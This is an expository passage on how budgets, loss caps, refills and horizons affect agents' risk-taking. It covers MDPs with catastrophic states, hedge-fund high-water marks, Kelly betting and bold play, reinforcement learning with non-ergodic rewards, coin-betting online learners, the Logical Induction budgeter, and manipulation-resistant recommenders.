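Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, solved 495 versions of a choice between a steady step and a gamble. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of step-by-step choice. Prospect theory describes people as cautious about gains and bold about losses.) The agent's position is its distance from ruin, and each reward equals the change in position. There is no last round, and the agent discounts future rewards, by 5% per step in the main examples. A loss of 50 counts as −50 even if the agent was only 10 away from ruin, so the agent doesn't have the free put that a cap on losses would give it.

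In the growth example, both actions improve the agent's position on average. The safe step always gains 1, while the gamble gains 24 with a probability of 65% and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. Ruin carries a penalty of 100. The best policy is to take the safe step at all 30 positions where one loss would mean ruin, giving up an average of 4.1 each time, and to gamble at positions further from ruin.

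In the decline example, both actions lose on average. The safe step loses 16. The gamble has a 40% chance of gaining 30 and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. The agent takes the safe step, which has the smaller average loss, unless that step would ruin it. This happens at the 16 positions nearest ruin, and the agent gambles there instead. Chen tested 69 decline cases, and the agent gambled next to ruin in all of them.

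The agent gambles there even though ruin carries a penalty of 100,000. Because both actions lose on average, it will eventually reach ruin under any policy and can only change when it incurs the penalty. At 10 units from ruin, the safe step triggers the penalty immediately and has a discounted value of about −95,000. The gamble has a 40% chance of moving the agent 40 units away, which would give it at least two more steps before it is close to ruin again. This raises the gamble's value to about −87,000.

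A larger penalty makes delaying ruin more valuable, which gives the agent more reason to gamble. Solving the same equations with smaller penalties gives a threshold of about 350. Below it, the agent takes the safe step right up to the end, so the decline example would show no desperation with the growth example's penalty of 100. Chen's result for the decline cases therefore depends on ruin being both certain and heavily penalized.

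Chen's agent receives the full penalty but can't avoid it, unlike the assistant in the previous section, whose floor cut off any heavier penalty. A penalty does encourage caution if there is a safe way out, as the growth example shows. Without the penalty of 100, an agent one unit from ruin would do better to gamble immediately than to take 30 safe steps to where gambling is less dangerous, because at a 5% discount per step, anything 30 steps away counts for only about a fifth of its value.

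Chen also trained a simple learning agent that didn't know the odds. After 500,000 training episodes, its estimates of each position's value correlated with the exact solution at 0.98 in the growth example and 1.00 in the decline example. So an agent can learn both habits by trial and error. But Chen's agent started from random positions and made half its training moves at random, so it reached ruin far more often than a company would tolerate in a live system. An agent that rarely reaches the limit has much less opportunity to learn caution.

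### Fund managers with no fixed end date

Hedge funds have long dealt with a similar problem. Many pay their managers a performance fee only when the fund's value rises above its previous peak, called the high-water mark. The fee is convex because the manager shares in new gains but doesn't pay back a share of losses. A risk-neutral manager who expected a single payment at the end of the year would want as much risk as possible.

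Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-water marks*, found that such a manager behaves much more moderately when the contract has no fixed end. He puts a constant fraction of the fund into risky assets, as certain risk-averse investors would. They conclude that convex, option-like pay leads to risk-seeking when combined with a finite horizon, but not by itself.

A loss costs this manager future fees, even though he pays nothing today. If a fund worth $100 million at its peak falls to $90 million, it has to gain 11% before he earns another performance fee. Drechsler (2011), in *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks*, compares the contract to a series of call options, each replaced, when exercised, by another with a higher strike price. Because the horizon is indefinite, gambling on the current option always puts the later ones at risk. Carpenter's manager, in the previous section, had one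 option and a fixed date, and his risk-taking grew without limit as the assets approached zero.

The manager in Panageas and Westerfield's model keeps his job as long as the fund has any money, and he gets nothing if he leaves. Drechsler adds a payoff for whatever he does next and a rule that investors dismiss him once the fund falls to a set fraction of its peak. Losses then give him a reason to take less risk, because they bring him closer to dismissal, and a reason to take more, because they put the next fee further off. He cuts risk as losses mount if his alternatives are poor, the dismissal point is close to the peak, or his regular management fees are high. Otherwise he raises it. The constant risk-taking that Panageas and Westerfield found lies exactly on the boundary between cutting risk and raising it.

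Evidence from real funds fits the idea that having a future to protect restrains risk-taking, though not enough to stop managers from raising risk after losses. Aragon and Nanda (2012), in *Tournament behavior in hedge funds*, found that managers were less inclined to increase risk after poor performance if they had high-water marks or if their funds faced little immediate danger of closing. The second finding counts against the expectation that the threat of a shutdown makes an agent careful. A manager who thinks his fund will probably close has little future left to protect, which puts him closer to Chen's decline example.

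Gadgil and Andrews (2024), in *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, used confidential filings to US regulators covering 10,274 fund-years from 2013 to 2022. In the second half of the year, the standard deviation of monthly returns was 0.2% higher for funds that had been below their high-water mark at the end of June than for other funds. The difference is modest compared with the average standard deviation of 4%, but it is in the direction of gambling. Funds whose investors could easily withdraw money raised their risk the most. In Drechsler's model, too, managers take more risk when losses cause investors to leave faster.

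### What predicts caution and what predicts desperation

A stopped agent loses the difference between what it could expect if it continued and what it gets after the stop. This loss is more useful to know than how harsh the cap looks, and it depends on several features of the arrangement.

| Feature | Predicts caution | Predicts desperation |
|---|---|---|
| Time left | Many profitable rounds remain | The task or contract is about to end |
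| Ways to avoid the stop | Some action keeps the agent going and earning | Every action leads to the stop sooner or later |
| What follows the stop | Nothing, or a poor alternative | A refill, a reset or a good alternative |
| Size of single losses | The budget can cover them | They can far exceed the budget |

The features can favor opposite choices, in which case the agent's choice depends on the specific numbers. In the coin game, a single loss can be ten times the agent's budget, which favors gambling, but nine rounds are enough to make the agent choose silver.

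Refills weaken caution because the agent loses less of its future when it goes broke. If someone gave the ten-round agent a fresh $1 whenever it went broke, and its score still left out the debts, a lost gold flip would cost it little more than its current dollar, so it would start with gold however many rounds remained. Monthly spending limits, like those AI providers offer, fall between a permanent stop and an immediate refill. An agent stopped on the 2nd of a 30-day month loses 28 days of work, while one stopped on the 29th loses a single day. If the agent's score covers the whole year, the limit therefore restrains it less as each month goes on.

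The time left affects an agent's choices only if the agent takes it into account. *Emergent Risk Awareness* points out that designers often have agents plan over a shorter period than the principal cares about, partly because planning further ahead takes more computation. An agent that looks only three rounds ahead in the ten-round coin game will begin with gold, as it would in the three-round game. Half the time, the first flip ends the run and leaves the principal $9 in debt, whereas ten silver flips would have left the principal with $11.

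## Kelly betting: sizing stakes when the bankroll is not refilled

Most of the agents in the previous section could accept or refuse a gamble but couldn't choose its size. An agent that can choose the size has another way to protect its future. Suppose it bets repeatedly on a coin that wins 60% of the time at even odds, and nobody replaces the money it loses. Every bet is favorable, so it should bet something. But if it stakes too large a share of its money each time, it will eventually lose almost everything.

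Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run. Kelly worked at Bell Labs, and his real subject was communication. His gambler receives results early over an unreliable wire, and at fair odds the best growth rate equals the rate at which the wire carries information. The gambler stakes the same fraction *f* of the bankroll in every round. After *W* wins and *L* losses, a starting bankroll *V*₀ has become

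*V* = *V*₀(1 + *f*)ᵂ(1 − *f*)ᴸ.

Over many rounds, the share of wins settles at the chance of winning, *p*, and the share of losses at *q* = 1 − *p*. The logarithm of the bankroll therefore grows in each round by an average of

*G*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + *q* ln(1 − *f*).

Expected log growth is highest where *p*/(1 + *f*) = *q*/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = *p* − *q*. For the 60% coin, the best stake is 20% of the bankroll, which then grows by about 2% a round. If a winning stake of 1 earns *b* instead of 1, the formula becomes *f* = (*pb* − *q*)/*b*, which is the average profit per unit staked, divided by the odds *b*. When the average profit is zero or negative, the best stake is zero.

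In five typical rounds, the bettor wins three and loses two. Staking 20% of the bankroll each round turns 100 into 100 × 1.2³ × 0.8² = 110.6. Staking 40% turns it into 100 × 1.4³ × 0.6² = 98.8, a loss of about 0.2% a round even though the coin favors the bettor. Growth turns negative at a stake of about 39%. The differences become very large over 100 rounds.

| Stake in each round | Median bankroll after 100 rounds, starting from 100 | Average bankroll |
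|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 | 724 |
| 20% | 749 | 5,050 |
| 40% | 78 | 220,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 8.3 billion |

The average bankroll keeps rising with the stake because each round multiplies it by 1 + 0.2*f*. An agent that maximises expected money therefore stakes everything on every round. Its probability of surviving ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, but if it survives it has 1,024 times its starting money, which brings the average up to 6.2 times the starting money. Kelly pointed out that such a gambler would certainly go broke if he carried on indefinitely.

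A long horizon doesn't help here as it did in the coin game, where the silver coin paid a dollar a round regardless of how much money the agent had. When an agent stakes a share of its bankroll, the value of its future depends on how much money it has. If it always stakes everything, each dollar it has with *n* rounds left is worth 1.2ⁿ dollars on average. Winning doubles the value of its future and losing reduces it to zero, so a 60% chance of winning is still attractive however long the game.

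Breiman proved in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) that, as the target fortune grows, no other strategy reaches it in a shorter average time than Kelly's. He also proved that the ratio of a Kelly bettor's fortune to that of a bettor using another strategy grows without limit, unless the other strategy becomes close to Kelly's in the long run.

### Two floors at 80

A log bettor maximises the average logarithm of its bankroll, so it bets the Kelly stake. With a bankroll of 100, it bets 20 on the 60% coin. A floor of 80 raises or lowers that stake, depending on who has to keep the bankroll above the floor.

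Suppose first that the bettor itself must keep its bankroll of 100 from falling below 80, which leaves a cushion of 20. It could stake all 20 in its last round, but losing that much any earlier would leave it unable to bet again. To keep playing, it can treat the cushion as its bankroll and stake a fifth of it, which is 4. If it loses, the cushion shrinks to 16 and the next stake is 3.2.

*Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns* (Grossman and Zhou, 1993) studies a stricter version in which the investor must never lose more than a fixed percentage of the highest wealth reached so far, so the floor rises with success. For a standard family of risk-averse investors, the best policy is again to invest in proportion to the surplus above the floor. With a limit of 20%, a bettor who wins the first stake of 4 has 104 and a new floor of 83.2. A fifth of the surplus is then 4.16, compared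 with 4.80 if the floor had stayed at 80. The rule is only approximate for bets made in separate rounds. *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (2005) shows that it can lose its long-run growth advantage when trading isn't continuous.

Now suppose that a sponsor tops the bankroll up to 80 whenever it ends a round below that. Raising the stake above 20 still leaves the bettor with 80 after a loss but gives it more after a win, so the best stake is all 100. The bettor then ends with either 200 or 80, a gamble it values as much as a certain 138.6, compared with 102.0 for staking 20. The sponsor pays 0.4 × 80 = 32 on average. The bettor would stake everything even on a coin that won only 25% of the time, although that bet loses half the stake on average before the top-up.

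Both bettors are equally risk-averse, and neither can end below 80. The first, who gets no refill, becomes more careful than an ordinary Kelly bettor. The second, whose sponsor refills the bankroll, stops being careful at all, so the refill must be what removes the caution. A floor on an agent's score has the same effect as the refill.

Kelly described a mild form of refill, in which a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value, because a loss this week does not reduce next week's stake.

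### Bold play when the odds are bad

Kelly's formula gives a stake of zero for an unfavorable game. A bettor may still have a reason to play, for example if they have 10 units and owe 20 tonight to a creditor who won't accept less. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, 18 of them red, so an even-money bet on red wins 47.4% of the time. The bettor can stake all 10 units at once or bet one unit at a time until they reach 20 or go broke.

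Staking everything succeeds 47% of the time. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives the chance for constant small bets. Going from 10 to 20 in single units, it is

1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)¹⁰) = 1/(1 + (20/18)¹⁰) ≈ 26%.

The small bets do worse because they add up to a larger total stake, and the casino keeps an average of 1/19 of every unit staked. The bold bettor stakes 10 units in total and loses about 0.5 on average, whereas the cautious one makes about 92 one-unit bets and loses about 4.8.

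Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in a 1965 book that "bold play" gives the best chance of reaching a target in an unfavorable even-money game. Bold play means staking the whole bankroll or just enough to reach the target, whichever is smaller. In a favorable game, small bets do better. With a coin that has a 60% chance of winning, a bettor who stakes one unit at a time turns 10 units into 20 about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a single bet of all 10.

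Bold play makes sense if only the target counts, the odds are against the bettor and there is no better way to get the money. It stops making sense if money short of the target has value. A principal who cares about the average outcome would rather keep the 10 units than play. But an agent scored only on reaching a profit target still has a reason to play boldly, even if its principal would much prefer 10 units to none.

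A deadline can also force large bets in a favorable game. With one round left and 10 units in hand, a bettor with the 60% coin must stake everything to reach 20. Breiman found that betting Kelly's fixed fraction gives close to the best possible chance of reaching a target when there are many rounds.

A limit on each stake can increase the losses of a bettor like this. If the casino allows only one unit at a time and the bettor keeps going until reaching 20 or nothing, the average loss rises from 0.5 to 4.8. This exposure cap makes each loss smaller but increases the total because it doesn't restrict the number of bets. Limits between one unit and no limit can also complicate the bettor's strategy. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that staking as much as the house allows is best if the limit divides the target exactly, but not necessarily otherwise.

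### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that Kelly's rule is not right for everyone. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011), a reprint of a 1979 paper, he conceded that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up ahead in a long game, but denied that this makes the rule right for someone with other tastes for risk. Such a person may value avoiding a rare disaster, or having a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, more than nearly always being ahead.

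The best stake on the 60% coin depends heavily on how the bettor values wealth. A bettor who values wealth *w* at −1/*w*, and so fears poverty more than a log bettor does, should stake about 10%. One who values it at √*w* should stake about 38%, close to the stake at which typical growth stops. A risk-neutral bettor should stake everything. These stakes stay the same however long the game lasts, so they never converge on Kelly's 20%.

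Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct and illustrates one of them with 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% on the stake. Full Kelly betting turned 1,000 into a median of 17,269, but one run ended with 18. Ziemba defends the rule mainly on practical grounds, arguing that it produces high growth most of the time and that investors who want less risk can bet a fraction of the Kelly stake. He also relays a reply from Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, that Samuelson assumes a bettor's utility of final wealth stays fixed as the game gets longer. If the bettor instead has a fixed utility for the growth rate achieved, Kelly's rule becomes the best in the long run.

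That reply shows when the rule is right, but it doesn't show that anyone should care about the growth rate. Kelly himself wrote that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the choice depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) connects the two positions by showing that, over a long horizon, an investor with constant relative risk aversion (a family of utilities that includes −1/*w* and √*w*) holds the portfolio that a Kelly investor would hold if the probabilities were different. On the 60% coin, the −1/*w* bettor stakes what a Kelly bettor would stake on a 55% coin, and the √*w* bettor stakes what a Kelly bettor would stake on a 69% coin. Both know the coin's true odds, but the −1/*w* bettor's utility gives so much weight to unusually bad runs, and the √*w* bettor's to unusually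 good ones, that those runs determine the stake, however rare they become.

Samuelson's objection means that long-run growth alone can't justify giving an agent a logarithmic score. The principal also has to care about what typically happens to one bankroll over time.

### Betting less when the odds are uncertain

Kelly assumed that the gambler knows the odds. If the bettor thinks the coin wins 60% of the time but it actually wins 55%, staking 20% gives slightly negative growth. Staking 10% gives growth of 0.5% a round, the maximum for a 55% coin. If the 60% estimate is right, the 10% stake still grows the bankroll at 1.5% a round, about three-quarters of the maximum. Gamblers call the 10% stake half Kelly, and any scaled-down Kelly stake fractional Kelly.

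The same stake follows from distrusting one's own estimate. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that betting a fraction λ of the Kelly stake is identical to betting full Kelly on a revised belief,

*p′* = λ*p* + (1 − λ)*p*ₘ,

where *p*ₘ is the probability implied by the market price. Even odds imply 50%, so a half-Kelly bettor who estimates 60% acts exactly like a full-Kelly bettor who believes 55%.

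How far to scale down the stake depends on how noisy the estimated advantage is. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) multiplies the full Kelly stake by *s*²/(*s*² + τ²), where *s*² measures how much true advantages vary between opportunities and τ² measures the error in estimating them. If the two are equal, half Kelly is best, and betting full Kelly on the raw estimate produces no growth. A trader should make this correction only once. If the forecasting model already pulls its estimates towards the average, halving the stake as well gives up growth for extra safety.

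*Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) compared ways of allowing for errors in probability estimates. A robust method earned the highest returns and wagered much less than standard Kelly betting.

Smaller stakes also reduce the chance of a large fall along the way. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) gives an upper limit on that chance, using *X*, the factor by which one round multiplies the bankroll, and λ, a measure of caution. If the average of *X*^(−λ) is at most 1, the chance of ever falling below a share α of the starting bankroll is less than α^λ. For full Kelly on the 60% coin, the condition holds with λ = 1, so the chance of ever falling below half is less than 1/2. For half Kelly, it holds with λ = 3, so the chance is less than 1/8. In Ziemba's simulation, half Kelly lowered the median result from 17,269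 to 8,043 but raised the worst from 18 to 145. It ended above the starting bankroll in 954 of the 1,000 runs, compared with 870 for full Kelly.

### Would a reward-maximising agent bet this way?

An agent that maximizes its expected winnings has no reason to bet the Kelly stake. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, using a coin that is equally likely to earn 50% of the stake or lose 40%. ("Non-ergodic" means that the average over many runs differs from the average over one long run.) The expected return is highest when the agent stakes everything, although the typical bankroll then shrinks by about 5% a round. The Kelly stake is 25% of the bankroll, and the typical bankroll then grows by about 0.6% a round.

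The agents were trained with proximal policy optimisation, and each resulting policy was then run 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting with a bankroll of 100. The median final bankroll was 0.00025 when the reward was the change in money, and 5,645 when it was the change in the logarithm of money. Staking a constant 25% of the bankroll would have given a median of about 50,000, so the second agent had not fully learned Kelly betting. The first agent had not fully learned to stake everything either, since doing so would have left it with far less than 0.00025.

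Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that staking everything remains optimal under a common alternative objective, the average reward per step, because it still averages over possible outcomes first. They review three methods that help. One learns a transformation of the returns from data, which is used in place of the logarithm when the designer doesn't know how rewards grow. Another adds the growth rate of a single run to the objective. The third leaves the rewards unchanged but makes the agent face the same choice many times within each training episode. So far, all three have worked only in fairly simple environments.

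The third method produces caution without changing the reward, but that caution depends on which outcomes the agent happens to see in training. An agent that stakes everything on the 60% coin for 30 rounds wins every round about once in 4.5 million attempts. In 100,000 training episodes, it has only a 2% chance of seeing this happen, so it will probably learn that staking everything is worthless. An agent that calculated the expected value correctly would still stake everything.

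An agent can avoid some long-run losses without a new objective. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that earns about 89 points a trip on a direct route and 80 on a safe one, but has a 1% chance of being destroyed each time it takes the direct route. An agent that maximizes its expected score for one trip takes the direct route. If its score counts 23 trips or more, the safe route has the higher expected total. The robot's future earnings don't depend on how much it has already earned, so it only needs a longer horizon, like the agents in the previous section.

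The principal may not want every agent to bet cautiously. If it gives 1,000 agents separate bankrolls, each with its own 60% coin, it can expect about six of them to survive ten rounds of staking everything, and those six will together hold about six times the original total. Over 30 rounds, the chance that even one survives is about 0.02%, so expected value is a reasonable guide for ten rounds but a terrible one for 30.

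A designer who switches to a logarithmic score has to be careful about clipping it. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a program needs some way to handle ruin, and a floor on the reward is an obvious choice. Suppose the floor is −0.9, which corresponds to losing about 59% of the bankroll in one round. With one round of the 60% coin left, staking everything scores an average of 0.6 × ln 2 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.06, about three times the 0.02 from Kelly's stake. Because the floor limits the penalty for ruin, the agent goes back to betting everything.

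## Bankrolls in online learning: learners that cannot lose more than they start with

A Kelly bettor needs a decent estimate of the odds, but online learning is the study of agents that start without one. The learner repeatedly makes a choice, sees the result, and gains or loses something. In this theory, the results can come from any source, even an opponent who picks them to harm the learner as much as possible.

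No learner can do well on every sequence of results, so researchers measure a learner's regret, which is what the best fixed choice would have earned over the same rounds minus what the learner earned. A good learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

### Learning by betting

*Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning* (Orabona and Pál, 2016) turns a betting rule into a learner with low regret. In round *t* the learner picks a number *w*ₜ, then sees a result *g*ₜ between −1 and 1 and earns *w*ₜ*g*ₜ. Here *w*ₜ is a stake, positive for heads and negative for tails, and *g*ₜ is the coin. In machine learning, *w*ₜ is usually a setting in a model, and *g*ₜ gives the direction in which changing that setting would have helped. The learner starts with a bankroll of ε and can't borrow, so it never stakes more than it has.

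Kelly's stake on an even-money coin with a known chance *p* of heads is a fraction 2*p* − 1 of the bankroll. The learner doesn't know *p*, so it uses the share of heads so far, pulled slightly towards one half. The fraction it stakes is then

βₜ = (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₜ₋₁)/*t*.

With a bankroll of 1, three rounds that come up heads, heads and tails go as follows.

| Round | Sum of past results | Fraction staked | Stake | Result | Wealth afterwards |
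|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Heads | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 on heads | Heads | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.00 on heads | Tails | 0.50 |

In the fourth round the learner would stake only a quarter of the remaining 0.50. The fraction it stakes is always below 1, so no sequence of results can make it go broke.

A learner that doesn't know the odds in advance ends with less than the best fixed betting fraction would have given it. If 70 of 100 tosses come up heads, the best fixed fraction is 40% of the bankroll on heads each time, which turns 1 into about 3,700, while the learner ends with about 298. Orabona and Pál prove that after *T* rounds the learner has at least 1/(2√*T*) of the best fixed fraction's wealth, or a twentieth after 100 rounds. If heads and tails split evenly, the best plan is not to bet, and the learner ends with about 0.08, though it can never lose more than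 the 1 it started with.

A guarantee about wealth converts directly into one about regret. Let *G* be the sum of all the results, and suppose the bettor always ends with at least *F*(*G*). Its earnings are then at least *F*(*G*) − ε. A fixed stake of *u* in every round would have earned *uG*, so

regret against *u* ≤ *uG* − *F*(*G*) + ε ≤ *F**(*u*) + ε,

where *F**(*u*) is the largest value that *uG* − *F*(*G*) can take for any *G*. The faster the guaranteed wealth grows with *G*, the smaller *F** is. For the rule above, Orabona and Pál show that the regret is at most

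|*u*|√(*T* ln(1 + 24*T*²*u*²/ε²)) + ε.

This bound grows only slightly faster than √*T*, so the regret per round goes to zero. When *u* is zero, meaning that the learner's rival never bets, the bound is just ε, which is the loss cap.

The rival isn't bound by the learner's budget. A fixed stake of 10 per round could lose 1,000 over 100 rounds, and a learner with a bankroll of 1 could not place even the first bet. On the sequence with 70 heads, that stake would have earned 400, while the learner earned about 297. The gap of 103 is part of what the learner gives up in exchange for the cap, and it is well below the bound of about 413.

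Betting algorithms are practical because they don't require anyone to choose a learning rate, the step size that ordinary gradient methods need. The best step size depends on how far the best setting is from the starting point, which is unknown in advance. On three regression datasets, Orabona and Pál found that the best learning rate depended entirely on the data, while their betting algorithm came close to the best-tuned result on each.

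The same method can choose among experts. Each expert has a bettor that bets on the expert doing better than the learner's current mixture. The learner weights each expert in proportion to its bettor's stake, ignoring negative stakes. With ten experts, 1,000 rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most about 126, or 0.13 a round.

### A wrapper that limits a trader's losses

The coin bettor's cap is part of its betting rule. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) built a wrapper that can cap any trader's losses. They wanted to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They treat each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, while a separate process proves theorems one after another.

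The prices count as good enough if no efficient trader can exploit them. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A profit or loss is possible if the trader would have it in some world that assigns true or false to every statement without contradicting what the process has proved so far.

The wrapper, called the Budgeter, takes a trader and a budget *b*. Each day it checks whether the trader's original orders up to the previous day would have lost *b* or more in any world that was possible at the time. If so, it places no more orders for that trader. Otherwise it calculates, for each world still possible, how much money the trader would have left and how much today's order would lose. If the order would overspend in any of these worlds, the Budgeter shrinks the whole order until it overspends in none of them.

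Suppose the budget is $5. On the first day the trader buys six shares in statement A at 50 cents each, so it will gain $3 if A is true and lose $3 if A is false. On the second day it orders eight shares in an unrelated statement B, also at 50 cents each, which would lose $4 if B is false. If neither statement has been settled, the worst world is the one in which both are false. The first bet leaves the trader with only $2 in that world, so the Budgeter halves the order to four shares. If the process had proved A overnight, the trader would have had $8 in every remaining world, and the Budgeter would have allowed the full order.

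After halving that order, the Budgeter bans the trader permanently because its original orders would have lost $7 in the worst world. The ban remains even if a proof of A on the third day rules that world out. The Budgeter therefore shrinks at most one order per trader. Like the stop-loss in the first section, it ends some runs that would have recovered.

The budgeted copy of a trader never loses more than *b* in any world still possible. If the original trader never risks reaching that limit, the copy makes exactly the same trades.

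The doubling bettor from the section on limited liability shows how a budget differs from a floor on the score. With a floor of −10 and credit for ten rounds, the bettor's average score was about +0.99. Under a Budgeter with a budget of 10, it stakes 1, 2 and 4, and then the 3 it has left instead of 8. It ends up 1 ahead with probability 14/16, 4 behind with probability 1/16 and 10 behind with probability 1/16, for an average of zero.

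### A firm of traders

Garrabrant and colleagues need a single trader that exploits the market whenever any efficient trader does. They list all efficient traders, numbered *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and make a budgeted copy of each one for every whole-dollar budget *b*. The firm adds up all the copies' orders, giving each copy a weight of 2^−(*k*+*b*). Trader 3 with a budget of $5 has a weight of 1/256, so it can cost the firm at most about 2 cents. The most that all the copies together can lose is

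Σ 2^−(*k*+*b*) × *b* = (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 1 × 2 = 2.

The firm employs infinitely many traders, some with budgets in the millions, and can't lose more than $2.

The method uses copies of each trader with different budgets because nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader has to risk, and any single budget would shut out traders that needed slightly more. One trader might have to be $50 down in some possible world before its profits start. A budget of $50 would stop it at that point, while a budget of $51 would let it continue. The $51 copy has a tiny weight, but because that weight is fixed, its share of an unlimited profit is still unlimited.

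Some traders should be shut out whatever the budget. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that buys 10 shares on a dip and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000. It makes money each time, but it doesn't count as exploiting the market because the amount it puts at risk grows without limit.

The last component sets each day's prices after examining the firm's planned orders. It chooses prices at which the firm gains at most 2^−*n* dollars on day *n* in any world, so the firm's total gain stays below $1. The firm therefore can't exploit the market, so no efficient trader can either. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical because it uses computing resources very inefficiently.

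### Wealth as a measure of trust

In the firm, a trader's weight is fixed from the start. In a market where traders reinvest what they win, their records change their influence. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* works out what happens if every trader bets the Kelly stake at the market price. Measured as shares of the total, let trader *i* have wealth *w*ᵢ and believe that an event has probability *p*ᵢ. The price at which purchases and sales balance is

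*p*ₘ = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ,

the average belief weighted by wealth. If the event happens, each trader's wealth becomes *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ/*p*ₘ, and if it doesn't, *w*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/(1 − *p*ₘ). Bayes' rule gives exactly the same update for the probability that trader *i*'s theory is correct, when the trader's wealth is the prior.

For example, two traders each hold half the money. Ann believes the event has an 80% chance and Bob 40%, so the price is 60%. Kelly's formula tells Ann to stake half her money on the event and Bob to stake a third of his against it. If the event happens, Ann wins Bob's stake, which is a sixth of all the money, and now holds 2/3. Bayes' rule also raises the probability of her theory from 1/2 to 2/3, because it gave the event twice the probability that Bob's did. If both traders keep the same beliefs, the next price is 67% because Ann holds more of the money.

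One simulation had 100 Kelly traders with fixed beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. After the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, traders with beliefs near 2/3 held most of the money. Money changed hands more slowly among traders who bet only a fifth of the Kelly stake, and the price in their market kept fluctuating, as if recent events counted more.

Because no trader can own more than the whole market, there is a limit to how much worse the market can predict than its best trader. A forecast's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a trader's total log loss is lower than the market's by *x*, the trader's wealth has grown by a factor of *eˣ*. A trader who starts with 1% of the money can grow it at most a hundredfold, so *x* is at most ln 100, or about 4.6. If 100 traders start with equal wealth, the market's total log loss never exceeds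 the best trader's by more than about 4.6, however many events they bet on.

A recommender system can use the same idea with reputation in place of money. Sellers have a motive to plant fake ratings, often from many invented accounts. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami summarise a defence they first published in 2007, the influence limiter. Before it recommends an item to a user, the system records how much each rater changed the prediction. Once the user has rated the item, the system raises the reputation of raters who improved the prediction and lowers the reputation of those who made it worse. Before the next item, it scales down each rater's influence so that the most damage their rating could do is no more than their reputation.

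Each rater starts with a reputation of *c*/*n*. If *c* is 1 and *n* is 100, a newcomer can do at most 0.01 units of damage. An attacker can build up more influence by giving useful ratings, but can then do only as much damage as those ratings prevented, plus the initial 0.01. An attacker with 100 fake accounts can therefore do at most 1 unit of net damage, however many items they rate.

The system ignores much of what honest newcomers know until they have built a reputation. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost per honest rater grows only with the logarithm of *n*/*c*, because a good rater's influence compounds. A rater whose reputation rises by 10% with each item needs about 48 items to get from 0.01 to 1. If the system had to withstand 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, the same rater would start at 0.0001 and need about 97 items.

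### How far luck can take a bankroll

All these schemes treat a large bankroll as a sign of skill. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance that luck alone would produce one. If a bettor starts with 1, bets only at fair odds and never borrows, the chance that its wealth ever reaches *m* is at most 1/*m*. The chance of growing twentyfold is therefore at most 1/20, however many rounds the bettor plays and however it sizes its stakes.

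A bettor that starts with 1, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. To see why, suppose it stops as soon as it has at least 20. Because its wealth is never negative, reaching 20 more than one time in 20 would bring its average wealth above 1, which fair bets can't do.

The second step fails if the bettor can borrow. Suppose the doubling bettor has 1 unit, opens with a stake of 19 and has credit for ten rounds. It ends with 20 units in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and owes 19,436 in the other.

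*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) builds an approach to statistics on this result. A scientist who doubts a hypothesis bets against it at the odds it implies, and the winnings measure the evidence against it. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) applies the usual 5% standard, under which the scientist can stop and reject the hypothesis as soon as their wealth exceeds 20 times its starting value. Conventional tests don't allow such flexible stopping, but many researchers do it anyway. In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists cited by Ramdas and colleagues, 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

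The same test applies to an agent that has turned $100 into $2,000, provided that nobody refilled its account or selected it from a group after seeing the results. Among 100 unskilled agents that each start with $100 and bet at fair odds, up to five could be expected to reach $2,000 at some point. Applying the test to the group's combined money avoids this problem, because the chance that their initial $10,000 ever grows to $200,000 is again at most 1/20.

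### Why these caps don't reward recklessness

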